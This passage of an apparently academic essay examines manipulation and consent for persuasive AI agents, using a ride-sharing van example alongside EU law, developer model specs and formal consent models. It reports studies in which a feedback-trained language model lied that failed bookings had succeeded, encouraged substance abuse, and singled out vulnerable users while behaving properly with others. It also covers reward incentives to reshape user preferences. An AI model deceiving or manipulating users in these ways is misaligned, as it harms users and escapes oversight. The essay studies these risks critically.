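El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft with almost the same elements. The Act thus requires both process harm and outcome harm. The ban probably would not cover Yuu, because wanting to eat breakfast does not harm anyone.

The article does not define "manipulative", but the Act's preamble covers both techniques that people are not conscious of and techniques that they are aware of but cannot control or resist. A technique therefore need not be covert, and an open appeal to guilt could in principle qualify. This puts the Act closer to Noggle's view than to that of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, because the test is whether the influence impairs the decision. Under the preamble, a provider need not intend the harm, and ordinary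 lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is open about its aims and helps people judge for themselves. One example is a wellbeing chatbot that steers users towards a healthy lifestyle. The chatbot falls under the ban in the EU's AI Act if it exploits individual weaknesses so that users take up dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water, and suffer serious harm as a result.

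Developers' own rules have no such threshold of harm. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith describe manipulation as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They avoid a circular definition by listing the legitimate means: sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and sound arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". They rule out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The test of accuracy and relevance is close to Noggle's idea of an emotion that suits the situation. It would allow the message about the missed appointment only if the message also gave a fair picture of the rider's share in it.

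Yuu's conversion would also break the rule against creating false impressions by any means, including actions and selective emphasis. Role-play is exempt only when both sides know that the words are a performance, and the participants did not know. The rules are a little looser for companies that build on Claude. They may switch off balanced presentation, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice, but may not have Claude use "genuinely deceptive tactics that could harm users". A company might try to argue that a harmless Yuu is allowed because the ban covers only tactics "that could harm users". The constitution states intentions, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of them. It fell far short in the conversations where Claude told users to leave their partners.

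The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's corresponding document for its models, forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. The last two resemble manipulation defined as hidden influence. The phrase "an agenda of its own" fits a chatbot that has picked up political opinions better than a persuasive agent, whose agenda belongs to the company that deployed it, such as a health insurer or van operator.

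None of these rules adopts Klenk's definition of manipulation as carelessness about a person's reasons, although it is the definition under which choosing true messages by their success rate most clearly counts as manipulation. A van service in Europe could probably keep a persuasion profile on every rider and use it each time the rider refused, without breaching Article 5(1)(a), so long as the walks were safe.

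## What makes consent valid, and how an agent can represent it

A van service could avoid some of these disputes by asking riders for consent. If a rider has agreed to receive walking suggestions, and to let the agent remember which reasons persuade her, it is harder to argue that either practice wrongs her. A person who consents permits someone else to do something that would otherwise infringe her rights. But people often tap "I agree" without reading the terms, so an operator needs to know when an agreement is valid consent. Its agent also needs a record of the agreement that it can check before acting.

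### Why consent changes what others may do

Driving away in someone's car is borrowing if the owner consents and theft if she does not. The legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander have called this the "moral magic" of consent. The usual explanation is that autonomy requires a person to control her own body and belongings, so she has rights that keep others away from them. But she also needs to be able to waive a particular right for a particular person, which she does by consenting. Otherwise she could never see a dentist, play football or lend a book.

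Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, argues that consent matters for more than the control it gives people. He calls the explanation based on control alone the Gate Opener Model. He imagines a wife, Mary, whose husband Ted does not think he needs her consent to have sex with her. Mary can put up a physical barrier at will, so nothing happens that she does not allow, and she has the moral power to decide whether Ted would wrong her. She has all the control that the Gate Opener Model says matters, yet something is badly wrong with the marriage because her refusal alone would not stop Ted. Healey's own Relational Model holds that consent also matters because it lets two people deal with each other on a shared understanding that each is guided by the other's yes or no.

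Healey answers the objection that Ted's disrespect is a separate fault, unrelated to consent, by arguing that Ted could stop being disrespectful only by letting Mary's consent guide him. Healey concludes that our interest in having others be guided by our consent is among the reasons for having rules about consent. The argument is convincing about the reasons for the rules, but it leaves open whether an encounter that Mary allows is non-consensual.

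Healey makes his claim about close relationships. He thinks it may extend to a surgeon one has just met, but is less sure about commercial dealings. Still, a rider who can mute the van app's notifications has a small version of Mary's barrier. Until she mutes them, the agent treats her refusal as a cue to try another appeal. A bandit algorithm does not weigh reasons, so it cannot respect a refusal in Healey's sense, but the people who decide what it does after a refusal can.

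### A state of mind or a signal

Hurd and another legal philosopher, Kimberly Ferzan, hold that consent is a state of mind. They argue that if consent matters as an exercise of autonomy, a person's choice should be enough, whether or not she expresses it. Others think consent requires communication. Healey reports an argument for this from the philosopher Renée Bolinger, who imagines a world in which a surgeon wrongs a patient by operating unless the patient stably wants the operation. Because a surgeon cannot see what the patient wants, a conscientious one may refuse to operate, and the patient loses a benefit he asked for. Bolinger concludes that a conventional signal, such as a signature, should normally be enough to give permission, whatever the signer privately feels.

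Healey adds a publicity condition, which requires that both people can observe the act of consent and that each knows the other can. A traffic light is public in this sense to two drivers if each can see it and knows that the other sees it too.

If consent is purely mental, it is hard to explain how a private thought changes what somebody else may do, but treating it purely as a signal makes it hard to explain what has gone wrong when someone signs by mistake. Alexander deals with some of these problems by separating wrongdoing from culpability. Suppose a traveller decides to abandon his suitcase at an airport but tells nobody, and a stranger takes it. On the mental view, the stranger has not wronged him, but she is still culpable because she had no reason to think he consented. A hybrid view requires both the state of mind and the signal.

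When agents can predict people, designers have a practical reason to require an act of consent. If consent were only a state of mind, an operator with a good enough model of a rider could claim to know that she consents without asking her. The publicity condition rules this out because the rider has done nothing that both sides could see.

### Singh's criteria

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh (2022) argues that AI researchers should build responsible autonomy on consent. He starts from agents that act for one person in ways that affect others. Suppose Alice's agent posts a picture of her with her friends. Alice has agreed, but the friends' privacy is also at stake, so the agent should obtain their consent too. Designers cannot write fixed rules in advance that are both strict and effective for every such case, so Singh wants agents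 to work out while running whose consent they need and whether they have it. He thinks this is a more useful research problem than trolley dilemmas, in which an agent makes one isolated choice and knows every consequence.

Singh lists nine criteria for consent and groups them by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's three ways a statement can be valid: as a fact, as an expression of the speaker's mind, and as an act that the social setting permits.

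- **Objective:** others can observe the consent (*visibility*), and nobody has coerced the person giving it (*free will*).
- **Subjective:** her relevant beliefs are true and complete (*truth*), she is mentally fit to decide (*capacity*), she believes and intends what she is agreeing to (*cognition*), and she is using her mental faculties (*attention*).
- **Practical:** she meets legal requirements such as a minimum age (*statutes*), the party seeking consent does not subjugate her (*power*), and that party does not mislead her (*honesty*).

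The grouping helps explain why philosophers disagree about consent. Those who treat it as a signal focus on visibility, while those who treat it as a state of mind focus on the subjective criteria. Singh requires both, which makes valid consent hard to achieve. Nobody pays perfect attention, for instance, but he does not say how inattentive a person can be before her consent becomes invalid.

In *More than just informed*, Chiang, Khan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 360 people about smart-home devices, asking how the acceptability of data collection depends on whether consent is freely given, revertible, informed, enthusiastic, specific and unburdensome. Singh's nine criteria don't cover whether a person can withdraw consent or how much trouble it is to give, although he does say that agents should seek explicit consent without becoming tedious. The ability to withdraw consent and the effort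 of giving it both matter for an app that someone uses twice a day.

### Notice and choice, and tacit consent

Most software meets few of these criteria. Singh traces current practice to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy, which led to the doctrine of notice and choice. This doctrine holds that a company respects people's privacy if it tells them what information it collects and shares, and asks them to agree. It spread because companies can easily implement it by writing a policy, adding a button and recording the click.

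Singh's main criticism is that users cannot work out what will happen to their information once companies combine and analyse it. A rider may understand that the van service knows her address but not realise that her refusals reveal which causes move her. She also cannot negotiate the terms, so if she needs the service she will accept them whatever they are, and her click reveals little about her wishes. Seymour, Alt and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Beyond Clicks*, add that cookie banners violate the requirements of informed consent and that transparency alone does not protect data. Longer notices would not solve this, because they make consent more burdensome and people read less of them.

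An operator might skip the button and treat use of the service as consent. John Locke argued similarly about governments, holding that nobody is subject to a society's laws without consenting to them, but that living in a country counts as tacit consent. In the 1960s the political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected, as Singh reports, that this makes consent meaningless. If residence is enough, people are subject to the same laws whether or not they consent. Pitkin thought we should instead ask whether the government is morally good enough to deserve obedience. In the same way, if boarding the van counts as consent to persuasion, every rider has consented, including those who would say no if asked. The operator would do better to defend how it treats riders.

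Tacit consent already has a role in health care. Dora is an automated voice system that phones patients of Britain's National Health Service, for example to check on them after cataract surgery. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for Dora's developer, judged that patients had a limited capacity to give informed consent to the system, but that accepting and continuing the call implied consent. They added that this may not be an undue constraint, because patients can often opt out of a form of care without having had the chance to opt in. Pitkin's objection is weaker here than it was against Locke, because hanging up is much easier than emigrating. But a patient may stay on the line only because she wants someone to check her eye, so her staying does not show whether she accepts the machine or is putting up with it.

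### A formal model of consent

An agent cannot check Singh's criteria, or anything else about consent, unless it has some representation of what a person has agreed to. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, supply one. They treat consent as an action that removes the normal consequences of infringing a norm that protects someone's sovereignty. By sovereignty they mean a person's rights over her body, her goods and the knowledge she possesses. They write each consent instance as a tuple, an ordered list of five items:

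⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩

*G* gives consent and *R* receives it. *N* is the set of norms they have agreed on, *g* is *R*'s stated goal, and *t* is the action that needs consent. An action is a pair ⟨*p*, *r*⟩, where *p* is its effect and *r* is the resource it uses or affects.

When the receiver has asked for consent, *N* must contain at least two norms, an authorisation and a commitment. The authorisation, ⟨*G*, *R*, *c*, ⟨*p*, *r*⟩⟩, permits the action while condition *c* holds. Here *c* = *c*(start) ∧ ¬*c*(end), so the permission applies from when the starting condition is true until the ending condition is true. The commitment, ⟨*R*, *G*, *p*, *g*⟩, binds the receiver to bring about its stated goal once it has acted. The parties can add further norms, as when someone lends a car but forbids the borrower to park it in a dangerous street.

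Apeiron and colleagues illustrate the model with Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for the faces in users' photos. Facebook allegedly broke an Illinois law by storing biometric data from the photos without consent. In the model, the user owns the photo and the account, and Facebook may not touch either without permission. The user authorises Facebook to scan a photo from when she uploads it until she deletes her account, and Facebook commits to suggesting a tag. The agreement does not lift the ban on storing biometric data, so Facebook violates the user's rights if it stores them, even though it had permission to scan the photo.

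The researchers built the model to meet four requirements, or desiderata, each of which they illustrate with a case:

- **Behavioural necessity and sufficiency:** consent requires an act, and the act is enough. The abandoned suitcase is their example of what happens without one.
- **Uniqueness:** consent covers one receiver, action, goal and set of norms, and a change to any of them requires new consent. A shop that infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, and starts recommending baby products, has gone beyond what she agreed to.
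- **Feasibility:** the receiver must be able to do what the consent permits. Someone who lends a friend a motorcycle that she knows is broken has given him nothing.
- **Temporality:** consent lasts until someone changes or withdraws it or its conditions end. If a parent lends a child the car and goes to sleep, the child still has permission.

### How an agent would use the model

Apeiron and colleagues give four algorithms. The first finds out whom to ask by looking up who owns the resource. If the agent owns it, or the owner has already authorised the action, the agent may proceed. Otherwise the algorithm returns the owner's name.

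In the second algorithm, the agent asks that owner for consent. It opens a consent instance in the *Negotiating* state, with no norms in it yet, and states its goal. The instance becomes *Active* if the two sides agree and *Deferred* if they don't, in which case every existing prohibition stands. Suppose Facebook asks to scan a photo in order to suggest a tag and collect biometric data, and the user agrees only to the tag. If Facebook accepts this condition, the consent becomes Active with a narrower goal. If it insists on the biometric data, it isn't allowed to scan the photo at all.

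The third algorithm combines these two to determine whether the agent may act. The fourth monitors active consents and makes its checks in a fixed order. A consent is *Unrealised* if the permission has ended and the agent never acted, *Violated* if either side has broken a norm, and *Honoured* if both have satisfied every norm. If someone has withdrawn, it moves to *Renegotiate*. Because the check for violations comes before the check for withdrawal, a receiver who breaks the terms cannot avoid a violation by then withdrawing.

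However, the monitoring rule counts a commitment as broken whenever the action has happened but the goal has not been met. If the monitor runs in the second between a scan and the resulting tag, it wrongly records a violation. A working version would need deadlines for meeting goals.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a consent record for robots that lists the person, the permitted types of action, the places, a start and end time, any exclusions, and whether the robot may pass the permission on to another machine, which by default it may not. This record is easier to check than Apeiron and colleagues' but contains no goal, so it cannot distinguish a robot that enters a bedroom to clean it from one that enters to map it. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) deals with software agents that accept one another's terms of service. Its scheme ties each consent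 to a particular version of the terms and records, in a log that nobody can overwrite, whether the agent later kept to them. Versions would also matter for a learning agent, because its behaviour changes with every reply it receives, so a rider who agreed in January may face a more persuasive agent in June.

Evidence that the formal model works is thin. Apeiron and colleagues tested it by working through nine variations of the Facebook case on paper. *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, tested the model in a simulation where software agents with three different personas shared resources. The simulation varied how sensitive the agents were to consent to study the effects on each persona and on the whole system. The thesis also reports that large language models can take in the consent model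 and reason with it. A simulation of this kind can show whether the rules run and how they affect a population of programs, but not whether people would recognise the result as consent.

### A rider agrees to walking suggestions

Suppose the van app asks a rider whether it may sometimes suggest a shared pickup point, and promises that the van will come to her door if she declines. She agrees, on condition that the agent asks only once per trip. The consent instance is

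⟨rider, agent, *N*, *g*, ⟨suggestionShown, attention⟩⟩

and *N* contains three norms:

- **authorisation:** ⟨rider, agent, tripRequested ∧ ¬vanDispatched, ⟨suggestionShown, attention⟩⟩, so the agent may make its suggestion after she books and before the van sets off;
- **commitment:** ⟨agent, rider, suggestionShown, *g*⟩;
- **prohibition:** the agent may not make another appeal for that trip once she has declined.

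An agent cannot properly promise the rider a goal *g* that depends on her own free choice. The operator wants her to walk, but if *g* were riderWalks, the agent would be committed to making her walk, and the monitor would record a broken promise each time she declined. A better goal is (accepted ∧ stopPickup) ∨ (declined ∧ doorPickup), which means that the van meets her at the stop if she accepts and at her door if she declines. This goal still reveals what the operator hopes for, and the operator can deliver it whatever she answers.

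| State | How the rider's consent would reach it |
|---|---|
| Negotiating | The app has asked, and she has proposed her condition |
| Deferred | The operator rejects the condition, so the agent may not send suggestions |
| Active | Both sides accept the terms |
| Unrealised | The van sets off before the agent has suggested anything |
| Renegotiate | She turns suggestions off before one arrives |
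| Violated | The agent makes a second appeal after she declines, or the van does not come to her door |
| Honoured | She declines and the van comes to her door, or she accepts and it meets her at the stop |

The ride-sharing agent that Sundaresan and colleagues designed would enter the Violated state the first time the rider declined, because its second prompt breaks the prohibition. The operator could avoid this by including the second prompt in the terms, so the rider would at least know about it.

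Honoured is a final state, so this consent covers one trip. Asking permission before every suggestion would annoy riders more than the suggestions do, so an operator would want to create a new instance for each trip based on the rider's original consent. Apeiron and colleagues do not say when this is allowed. They also do not limit how often the agent can ask for consent. If a rider refuses to receive any suggestions, the consent is Deferred, and the agent can open a new negotiation at her next booking.

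Some of Singh's criteria are easy to meet in this case. The rider's tap is visible, the app can check her age, and most riders have the capacity to decide. Truth and honesty depend on the wording of the screen. If it mentions suggestions but not the persuasion profile, the rider's beliefs are incomplete. If it promises comfortable walks when the agent's reward depends only on distance, the operator has misled her. Cognition and attention are harder to establish, because the log records a considered yes and a hurried one in the same way. The app could help a little by asking her to choose between two equally prominent buttons, with neither preselected.

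Free will and power are the difficult conditions to meet in Wilson, where most riders have no car. Having no alternative does not in itself make consent unfree. A patient with appendicitis has no good alternative to surgery, but her consent is still valid. A penalty for refusing would make a rider's consent unfree, so the operator would have to guarantee that no one is penalised for refusing. Riders may not believe this guarantee, since they cannot tell whether a booking failed because the vans were full or as a punishment.

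The power criterion is harder to apply because Singh's word, "subjugated", is so strong. If it covers any serious dependence, no patient or bus passenger could ever consent to anything, but if it covers only domination, nearly everyone meets the criterion. Singh asks whether consent is right when it comes from someone desperate, and gives that question as a reason for lawyers to look beyond what a person has said. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, find the same problem across US law, which has come to rely more on consent while imbalances of power and information give more reason to doubt it. For the van service, a sensible reading is that a rider's dependence does not invalidate her consent, but the operator may not use that dependence to get terms she would reject if she had a car. By that standard, a single suggestion with a guaranteed door pickup is probably acceptable, but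 making the persuasion profile a condition of booking is not.

A group of riders would have more bargaining power than one rider. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes assemblies that give or refuse consent collectively where individual consent is not feasible, and suggests they could replace notice and consent. Riders in Wilson could use an assembly to decide how often the agent may ask and which appeals it may use. But if the assembly's consent bound riders who had voted no, Pitkin's problem would arise again, so each rider would still need a way to opt out.

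### Whether attention is a resource

The example lists the rider's attention as a resource because the model requires one, but attention is not obviously part of her body, goods or knowledge. Apeiron and colleagues allow for actions that affect no resource, and these have no owner whose consent the agent could seek. On a strict reading, an agent that only talks would never need consent, however it talked.

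Adding attention to the list is reasonable up to a point, since a person has a limited amount of it and an app can waste it. But the agent would then need permission for every message, even a notice that the van is late. A designer could exempt useful messages, but would then have to decide which messages wrong people if sent without consent, and the notion of a resource does not help with that decision.

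Consent is harder to apply to a change in someone's preferences than to the loan of a car. When a borrower returns a car, the owner can judge whether the borrower kept to the terms. If an agent changes what a rider wants, she will judge the change by her new preferences. This raises the separate question of whether a person can consent to influence on her own will.

The model handles the persuasion profile better. The rider may not know that she gives in whenever someone mentions senior citizens, so the profile is not knowledge she possesses. But a designer can treat the profile the way Apeiron and colleagues treat biometric data, as derived from a resource that belongs to her, in this case her replies. Storing the profile is then a separate action, ⟨profileStored, replies⟩, which her permission for suggestions does not cover.

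The model also leaves out most of what makes consent valid. Apeiron and colleagues adopt the hybrid view, on which consent needs both a state of mind and an act, but their algorithms check only that the two sides agreed. They write that the model can help to identify insincere consent and deception, and it can when a receiver fails to achieve its stated goal. But it will miss a receiver that achieves its stated goal while secretly pursuing another, unless the giver has prohibited the hidden goal. The third algorithm has the agent decide what goal to state, because agents may announce a goal that differs from their real one.

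Finally, the model assumes that each resource has one owner. But an appeal that mentions an ill passenger uses information about that passenger, so the agent needs the passenger's consent too. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) lists consent involving several parties as future work, along with testing the model against people's intuitions about consent and studying how serious different violations are.

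### Consent under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to the use of personal data to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence and preselected boxes do not count. The organisation must be able to prove that it has consent, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

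These conditions cover much of the same ground as Singh's. An unambiguous act is visible, and informed consent requires truth and honesty. The requirement that consent be specific is closer to Apeiron and colleagues' uniqueness. The GDPR is stricter about power than the reading suggested for Wilson. Under its preamble, consent is not freely given if a person cannot refuse without detriment, and is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly if one is a public authority. A European city that ran a van service for people without cars would therefore have trouble relying on their consent.

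An agent's operator might not need a rider's consent to use her personal data, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for doing so under the GDPR. A city can often rely on its public tasks instead, and a private operator can often rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the rider's. The GDPR regulates the use of data, not influence as such, so a rider who consents to the processing of her replies has not thereby agreed to be persuaded.

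The EU is considering the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and the rules on cookies. The member states' governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The package is not yet law, and GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands* confirms that the present conditions for consent still apply.

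The EU Council would let sites use cookies without consent for six purposes, such as counting their audience. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the European Commission, which proposed the Digital Omnibus package, wanted to limit "consent fatigue". The Council rejected the Commission's plan to make websites obey a preference that users set once in their browser, although this would have spared people most consent requests. Under the Council's position, a site would have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). A van app could adopt a similar rule for riders who refuse suggestions, which would fill the gap that Apeiron and colleagues leave after a Deferred consent.

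The more important change for persuasive agents is a proposed article that, according to Cornelißen, would let companies develop and operate AI systems with personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on that ground to train their models, though its legality has been disputed. Under the current GDPR, public authorities cannot use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a city would gain little. A private van company could cite the new article when its agent learns from riders' refusals. The rider would keep her right to object, but could use it only if she knew the profile existed.

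## Whether a person can consent to being persuaded

Suppose the van company asks a rider whether its agent may try to persuade her to walk more often, and she agrees. Her consent is based on what she wants now, but the agent is meant to change what she wants. She may also have been persuaded to agree, because a company that lets a bandit algorithm choose its appeals could let the same algorithm choose the wording of the consent screen. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which concerns social robots, argues that however well informed a user is, she has not consented if the decision was never truly hers.

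The company can write the consent screen once, in neutral terms, and prevent the learning algorithm from altering it. The change in the rider's preferences is a harder problem, because she is consenting to that change.

### The case for treating consent as enough

People often ask others to help them change their own desires. A smoker pays a therapist to make cigarettes less attractive, and someone who finds opera dull takes a course hoping to come to like it. Both have what Frankfurt would call a desire about their desires, and a persuader who helps them satisfy it seems to serve their autonomy.

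People can consent in advance to something they may later refuse. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Some people with bipolar disorder sign directives while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a later episode even if they refuse at the time. But Ulysses expected to recover his judgement once the ship had passed the island, whereas the operator of a persuasive agent hopes for a lasting change and nobody expects the person to change back.

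An early ethical code for persuasive software, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999), also relies on consent. Under its golden rule, designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. This rule is easy to apply, but it concerns the designer's consent, not the user's. A healthy designer might accept a campaign for ten-minute walks that a user with a bad leg would refuse. Another principle asks designers to disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except where disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. This broad exception allows well-meaning designers to conceal methods that work only on people who don't know about them, and those are the methods users would be most likely to object to.

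Designers also cannot assume that users are willing to be persuaded. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The operator therefore has to ask users for consent and know how much consent given in advance can cover.

### Unforeseen methods, later approval and withdrawal

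A patient who consents to surgery knows roughly what the surgeon will do, but a rider who consents to being persuaded by a learning agent knows less about what she is agreeing to. The agent finds its methods by trial and error, so on her first day nobody can tell her that it will settle on mentioning disabled passengers.

Unforeseen methods do not always invalidate consent, however. A runner can safely let a coach push her in ways she could not have listed beforehand, because coaches work within a familiar range of methods and can explain what they are doing. A rider could become similarly familiar with the ride-sharing agent's methods, since it has only eight value phrases and the rider could read all its sentences in a few minutes. A language model that composes its own messages has no fixed set of sentences to read, so its users would have to consent to rules about which kinds of argument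 it may use.

Riders' later approval looks like a weak defence for the operator to offer, even if most riders, asked after six months, are glad that the agent changed their habits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a case that suggests why. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learnt that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely content. Her approval is no evidence that the influence was legitimate, because any sufficiently effective influence would have produced it.

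But this objection goes too far if it discredits all approval that an influence has helped to produce. The person who took the opera course also judges it by a taste that the course gave her, but her approval counts for more than Alice's because she can now hear things in the music that she missed before, and can point them out to a friend. Alice has only stopped worrying about risks that are as great as ever. Later approval is therefore some evidence when the person can say what she has learnt, and better evidence if the operator asks after the agent has been silent for a while.

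The right to withdraw consent protects a person only while she can still see a reason to use it. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which consenting undermines a person's later self-determination in ways she could not have understood at the time. If an agent has persuaded a rider that only selfish people refuse to walk, she is still free to turn it off, but she now thinks doing so would be selfish.

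The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who tries to guard against such a change. He knows that he will inherit land in middle age and fears that he will have grown conservative by then. He signs a document, which only his wife can revoke, giving the land to the peasants, and asks her never to revoke it even if he begs. A rider could do the same on a small scale by telling the app never to suggest more than 300 metres unless she raises the limit, and to wait a week before any increase takes effect, during which the agent sends her no messages. A delay is better than a permanent lock because she may change her mind for good reasons, as the nobleman might have done.

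These replies are convincing when the change is narrow, because a rider who has come to like short walks keeps nearly all the values she could use to criticise the agent. The replies are much less convincing when an agent works on someone's religion, politics or attachment to the agent itself, because such a change can remove the person's grounds for objecting.

### Why an agent can gain by changing what a user wants

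An agent's reward can favour changing a user's preferences even if nobody intended this. Suppose the reward is the distance walked multiplied by the rider's satisfaction, as in one of the ride-sharing agent's two formulas. If the agent suggests walking 100 metres, the rider accepts and rates the walk at 0.8. If it suggests 300 metres, with messages about what good neighbours do, she also accepts but rates the first five walks at 0.1. After that she sees long walks as her duty and rates them at 0.7.

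| Strategy | Reward per trip, trips 1–5 | Reward per later trip | Total after 6 trips | Total after 7 trips | Total after 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her preferences alone | 80 | 80 | 480 | 560 | 8,000 |
| Change her preferences | 30 | 210 | 360 | 570 | 20,100 |

From the seventh trip onward, the agent earns more total reward by changing her preferences. If she judged all hundred long walks by the preferences she had when she signed up, they would be worth only 3,000. Including her satisfaction in the reward formula doesn't protect her, because the formula uses whatever standard of satisfaction she has at the time. Sundaresan and colleagues gave their simulated riders fixed walking tolerances, so the agent had little opportunity to gain this way in their tests.

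Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions *R*_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the agent may change θ as well as the world, so the same event can score differently before and after the action. In their example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. The total score is zero after two exposures and positive from the third.

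A designer therefore has to decide which of the user's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a fault in each:

| Objective | Preferences that score the agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Rewards any change that she ends up approving |
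| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the agent | Gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided the agent does not alter their development | May leave the agent almost nothing to do |
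| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Some bad influence pays at once, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have, each of which must rate the agent at least as well as no agent | Often permits only inaction |

An operator who treats the agreement at sign-up as final is choosing something like the initial reward. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit that shows the fault in this choice most clearly. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served his first wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there. An operator who relies on later approval is choosing something like the final reward, which leads to Alice's case. The ParetoUD objective resembles requiring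 consent from every person the user might become. A short, safe walk might pass this test, but a campaign to make her feel that long walks are her duty would not.

The examples are tiny models, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for the problem in a working language model by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. As a booking assistant, the model learnt to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, or to make them doubt whether they should travel. As a therapist, it learnt to encourage substance abuse and violence in users who would reward it for doing so.

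The researchers then made only some of the simulated users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learnt to recognise them and behaved properly with the others. An operator who checked consent or satisfaction across all users would probably have missed this. However, the vulnerable users were easy to recognise because their descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

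In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed dilemmas with one of three language models. The models made no recommendations and left the decision to the participant, yet in all three groups the average participant's priorities shifted towards personal concerns. Participants rated the conversations favourably, and their ratings did not reflect the shift. The effect was temporary and the dilemmas were not the participants' own. Still, the finding complicates any consent procedure, because people's values can move in a common direction during a conversation even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

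The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that current methods of training on human feedback may reward manipulation, and that training a model on whether it convinced people makes it more persuasive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes one possible result, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually gives users preferences that suit its own objectives and then appears to serve those users by satisfying them.

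*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much an agent may influence a user's preferences. The designer measures the distance between the preferences the user is likely to develop with the agent and those she would develop under a baseline. A budget *B* caps the total divergence over a period, and a second limit, δ_max, caps the shift in any single step. A rider could consent to such a budget, for instance by agreeing that the agent may raise the distance she is content to walk by at most 50 metres a month. She would at least know what she was agreeing to. But the baseline is hard to establish for one person, and a cap on the amount of change applies equally to a useful discovery and a new source of guilt.

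### Four forms of consent, and the second request

An operator can ask for consent to persuasion at several levels of detail. These levels have different consequences when a rider has declined a suggestion to walk and the agent is about to try again by giving a reason.

| Form of consent | What the rider agrees to | What it permits after she declines |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket agreement | The app may send her persuasive messages | Any appeal, any number of times |
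| Consent to a goal | The app may help her walk more | Any appeal that serves this goal |
| Consent to kinds of appeal | The app may mention her health and other passengers' needs, but nothing else | A further appeal of a kind she has listed |
| Consent to each message | Nothing until the app asks whether it may give her another reason | One appeal, if she says yes |

Blanket agreement is the weakest form of consent, because the rider doesn't know what she is permitting. Consent to a goal is better, since it gives her a standard for criticising the agent, but it doesn't limit the means. If she has agreed to be helped to walk more, an agent could shame her into walking and still be pursuing the goal she agreed to.

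Letting people consent to particular kinds of appeal works well with a bandit algorithm. Before learning starts, the operator removes every appeal that the rider has not approved, so the algorithm cannot learn that a forbidden one works. The operator also learns from her choices which motives she is content to be moved by. She may misjudge how an appeal will feel after she has heard it many times, so she needs to be able to change the list. The list also does not limit how often the agent may appeal to her.

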